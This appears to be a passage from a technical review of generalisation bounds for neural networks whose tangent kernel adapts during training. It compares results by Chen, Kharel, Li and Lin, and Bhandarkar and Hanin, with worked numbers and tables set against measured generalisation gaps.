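The kernel depends on the data, so Chen and colleagues consider all the networks that the same procedure would produce from other training sets. They prove that replacing one of n examples changes the weights by only order 1/n at any fixed training time T. Kernels from different samples are therefore nearly alike, and ε accounts for the remaining difference. The proof requires limits on how fast the loss and its gradient change with the weights. For non-convex losses, ε is at most of order the smaller of e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) and √(T/n), up to logarithms. This bound goes to zero as n grows if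 T is fixed, but not if T grows in proportion to n.

If the kernel does not move, the main term reduces to the fixed-kernel bound. For a linear predictor on fixed features with squared loss and zero starting weights,

Γ ≤ √K_max × √(y′K⁻¹y) × ‖y‖/n,

where K_max is the largest diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K. With labels of ±1 and the ReLU tangent kernel, the right-hand side is √(y′H⁻¹y/2n), half the leading term of Arora and colleagues. For the two inputs at 60 degrees under that kernel, it is 0.87 for equal labels and 1.22 for opposite ones.

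The remainder does not simplify as well. Fitting the part of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes time of about n/λ. The eigenvalues of H average 1/2, so fitting every component requires T to be at least of order n, and at that scale ε no longer shrinks. For a fixed kernel, the full theorem is therefore useful only when the labels lie along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues grow with n, as happens when the data form tight clusters.

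Chen and colleagues also calculated Γ for a task on which features change. The inputs are Gaussian, the label depends on one unknown direction, and all neurons share a single trainable direction. Bietti and colleagues had already proved that gradient flow finds the unknown direction. If s and p are the lowest and highest degrees among the target's non-constant parts, Chen and colleagues conclude that Γ vanishes once n is well above d^(s/2+2), compared with about dᵖ examples for a kernel.

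That count is too optimistic. Their calculation makes Γ vanish only if the penalty on the output weights is well below 1/√d. The theorem of Bietti and colleagues requires the number of examples to be at least dˢ divided by the fourth power of that penalty. Together, these conditions require more than d^(s+2) examples. For a target with a linear part and a degree-5 part in 100 dimensions, that is about a million examples, compared with 10 billion for a kernel. For a pure cubic harmonic, however, the requirement is d⁵ examples, which is worse than the kernel's d³.

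Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons and a smooth activation on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Γ rose and levelled off with the measured gap between test and training loss. An older norm-based bound gave 12,557 for the same network, far above Γ. Randomising more of the labels increased both Γ and the gap. Γ also followed the gap for a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent.

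These experiments evaluate only Γ, so they show that it tracks the generalisation gap but do not establish a bound below 1. In the stochastic version of the theorem, the weights train on each batch for one unit of time, so T is the number of batches, and the remainder term is of order T/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term reaches 1 after about 220 batches when the training set has 50,000 images.

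The theorem allows the kernel to depend on the labels, but in general it does not predict the resulting kernel. Γ is low when gradients shrink quickly, which usually cannot be checked without training the network.

### The dimension of the trained tangent features

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study only the end point of training, a local minimum of the squared loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. They fix the inputs and treat only the label noise as random. The gap in their theorem therefore compares the loss on the training labels with the loss on fresh labels for the same inputs, and does not measure performance on new inputs.

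For a linear model, the effective dimension counts the directions in which the predictor can fit the labels despite the penalty. After the Gram matrix is divided by n, each of its eigenvalues μ contributes (μ/(μ + λ))², which is close to 1 when μ is far above λ and close to 0 when it is far below. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 2.1.

For a network, Kharel and colleagues use the tangent features at the trained weights and define

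d_eff = trace((Ĥ⁻¹Ĝ)²).

Here Ĝ is the average of gᵢgᵢ′, where gᵢ is the list of tangent features of input i, and Ĥ is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised training loss. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Ĝ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as 1/n times the Gram matrix of the after-kernel.

At a local minimum, a small change in label k changes the prediction on input j at the rate gⱼ′Ĥ⁻¹gₖ/n. This rate includes the label's effect on the features, so the argument avoids the flaw in the two-input example. The squares of these rates, summed over all pairs of training inputs, equal d_eff. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², a standard inequality turns the rates into a limit on how much the predictions vary with the noise. The expected gap is then at most

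√(8σ²RD/n) + 2σ²D/n,

where R is the expected training loss and D the expected value of d_eff. The number of weights does not appear.

The theorem assumes that the formula for the rates holds for almost every set of labels, which rules out certain jumps between minima. Kharel and colleagues checked this on a network of 20 ReLU neurons with 64 examples, changing one label gradually along 24 paths. The formula matched the measured changes on 13 paths, but on six of those the curvature was negative, so training had not reached a minimum. On the other 11, the median relative error was 36 per cent, and an input typically lay almost exactly where a ReLU neuron switches on or off.

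Training can lower the effective dimension considerably. Kharel and colleagues trained a network of 512 neurons (51,712 weights) on 4,096 inputs from a four-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. The median effective dimension in the linear formula fell from 12.6 at initialisation to 3.52 after training. However, both figures were calculated at a penalty of about 0.01, roughly 256 times the penalty used in training. At about eight times the training penalty, the trained network's effective dimension was already 36.7.

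They also evaluated the formula for the gap on other tasks, with σ² = 1 and a penalty chosen after training. The table compares the resulting scores with the measured gap between test and training loss on new inputs.

| Data | Examples | Estimated dimension | Score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 2,048 | 30.1 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Wine quality ratings | 2,048 | 76.8 | 0.291 | 0.156 |
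| Synthetic, four-dimensional surface | 512 | 176 | 1.182 | 0.553 |
| Synthetic, eight-dimensional surface | 2,048 | 345 | 0.768 | 0.472 |

Both real datasets have scores well below 1, but 0.5 is the more demanding threshold for them. Kharel and colleagues rescaled the labels to variance 1 and measured half the squared error, so always predicting the mean gives a loss of about 0.5. The published medians imply training losses of about 0.10 for house prices and 0.16 for wine. Adding the scores to these losses gives about 0.24 and 0.45, so both would be informative, though the wine result only barely.

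The scores are not certified bounds, however. The theorem requires the training penalty and covers fresh labels only at the training inputs. Also, wine ratings are whole numbers, so their noise cannot be Gaussian.

Like Γ, d_eff measures a kernel that training has already produced. Kharel and colleagues show that it is small when the trained tangent features cluster around a few centres and the curvature is well behaved. This can happen when the inputs produce only a few on/off patterns among the neurons. Kharel and colleagues leave open when training leads to so few patterns.

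### Eigenvalues that adapt to the target

*Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a simpler model in which the kernel's adaptation can be followed. Li and Lin write the target as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions eⱼ with coefficients θⱼ. Regression with a fixed kernel scales eⱼ by √λⱼ, where λⱼ is its eigenvalue, and learns a weight βⱼ for it. Li and Lin replace √λⱼ with a trainable number aⱼ that starts at √λⱼ, and train it together with βⱼ. The eigenfunctions stay the same while the eigenvalues aⱼ² change.

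With unlimited noiseless data, each component evolves separately:

daⱼ/dt = βⱼ(θⱼ − aⱼβⱼ) and dβⱼ/dt = aⱼ(θⱼ − aⱼβⱼ).

Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially until the model fits the component. Suppose θⱼ = 1 and the initial eigenvalue is 0.0001. A fixed kernel needs about 46,000 units of time to learn 99 per cent of the component. The adaptive model needs fewer than 8, and its eigenvalue rises to about 1.

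Early stopping limits the same growth for noise. Li and Lin stop at a time of order √n. With 10,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the noise in each coefficient is about 0.01, so its growth factor over 100 units of time is e¹, or 2.7. For a true coefficient of 0.1, the factor would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if the model did not fit the coefficient first. Li and Lin prove for finite samples that eigenvalues of components well above the noise grow to at least a constant times |θⱼ|, while those of small noise components stay near their starting values.

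The gain depends on how badly the initial kernel suits the target. Suppose the target's jth largest coefficient has size j^(−(p+1)/2) and belongs to eigenfunction number j^q in the kernel's order, so a larger q means worse misalignment. With the best stopping time, the fixed kernel's squared error falls like n^(−p/(p+q)), while the adaptive model's falls like n^(−p/(p+1)) up to logarithms, provided the initial eigenvalues decay fast enough. For p = 2 and q = 6, halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data with the fixed kernel and 2.8 times as much with the adaptive one. The fixed kernel's best stopping time depends on p and q, which are unknown in practice, but the adaptive model's does not.

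The adaptive model partly answers the critique of fixed kernels, since the labels determine which eigenfunctions it uses. For example, the product of three unknown signs out of 100 is one of the 161,700 eigenfunctions of degree 3, and its coefficient of 1 should stand out clearly from noise of size 0.01. By the counting argument, a fixed kernel with 10,000 examples captures at most 6.2 per cent of such a target on average. However, the adaptive model would still have to train a separate eigenvalue for each candidate eigenfunction.

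When the target is a cubic harmonic along an unknown direction of the sphere, its typical coefficient in any fixed basis of the 171,600 cubic harmonics is about 1/√171,600, or 0.0024, which is below the noise level with 10,000 examples. The coefficients exceed the noise level only when n is greater than about 171,600, the same d³ scaling as for a fixed kernel. Adapting the eigenvalues helps when the target uses few of the existing eigenfunctions, but this target uses nearly all of them.

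Learning a new direction requires changing the eigenfunctions as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a model that also learns a rotation of the eigenfunctions. In a simulation with 500 components, training moved the target's weight towards the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They present the model as a prototype and do not prove that it converges or generalises better.

### What can be calculated before training

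The fixed-kernel bound needs only the architecture, the inputs and the labels, but a bound that lets the labels shape the kernel usually needs more information.

| Quantity | What it takes to calculate it | Can labels change the kernel? | Result on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label complexity y′H⁻¹y | Architecture, inputs and labels | No | Main term small for true MNIST labels |
| Γ (Chen and colleagues) | The full training run | Yes | Main term tracks the gap |
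| d_eff (Kharel and colleagues) | The trained weights | Yes | Scores of 0.137 and 0.291, not certified |
| Adaptive-eigenvalue rate (Li and Lin) | The initial kernel and the size and order of the target's coefficients | Its eigenvalues only | None, since the constants are unspecified |

None of the three newer results certifies a value below 1 on a real dataset.

If a bound is available only after training, testing on held-out data is a simpler way to estimate the error. For a classifier, 2,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the true error rate to within about 3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the architecture and however the kernel changed. Γ and d_eff are more useful for explaining the generalisation gap than for measuring it. Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring Γ during training to choose a stopping time without test data.

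The formula of Bhandarkar and Hanin is an exception, because it uses the inputs, labels, step size and depth to predict how the kernel changes, at least for one training step in a linear network. They also derived the resulting test error for inputs with extra variance along one direction. If no direction has extra variance, or if that direction is unrelated to the target, no combination of step size and ridge penalty beats the best-tuned ridge regression on the original kernel.

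When there are one fifth as many examples as coordinates and the variance along the special direction is 11 times the usual, they prove an advantage if the target's squared strength along that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. The step improves the regression by multiplying every prediction by the same constant, which offsets the shrinkage from the ridge penalty. It doesn't help a classifier that takes the sign of the prediction.
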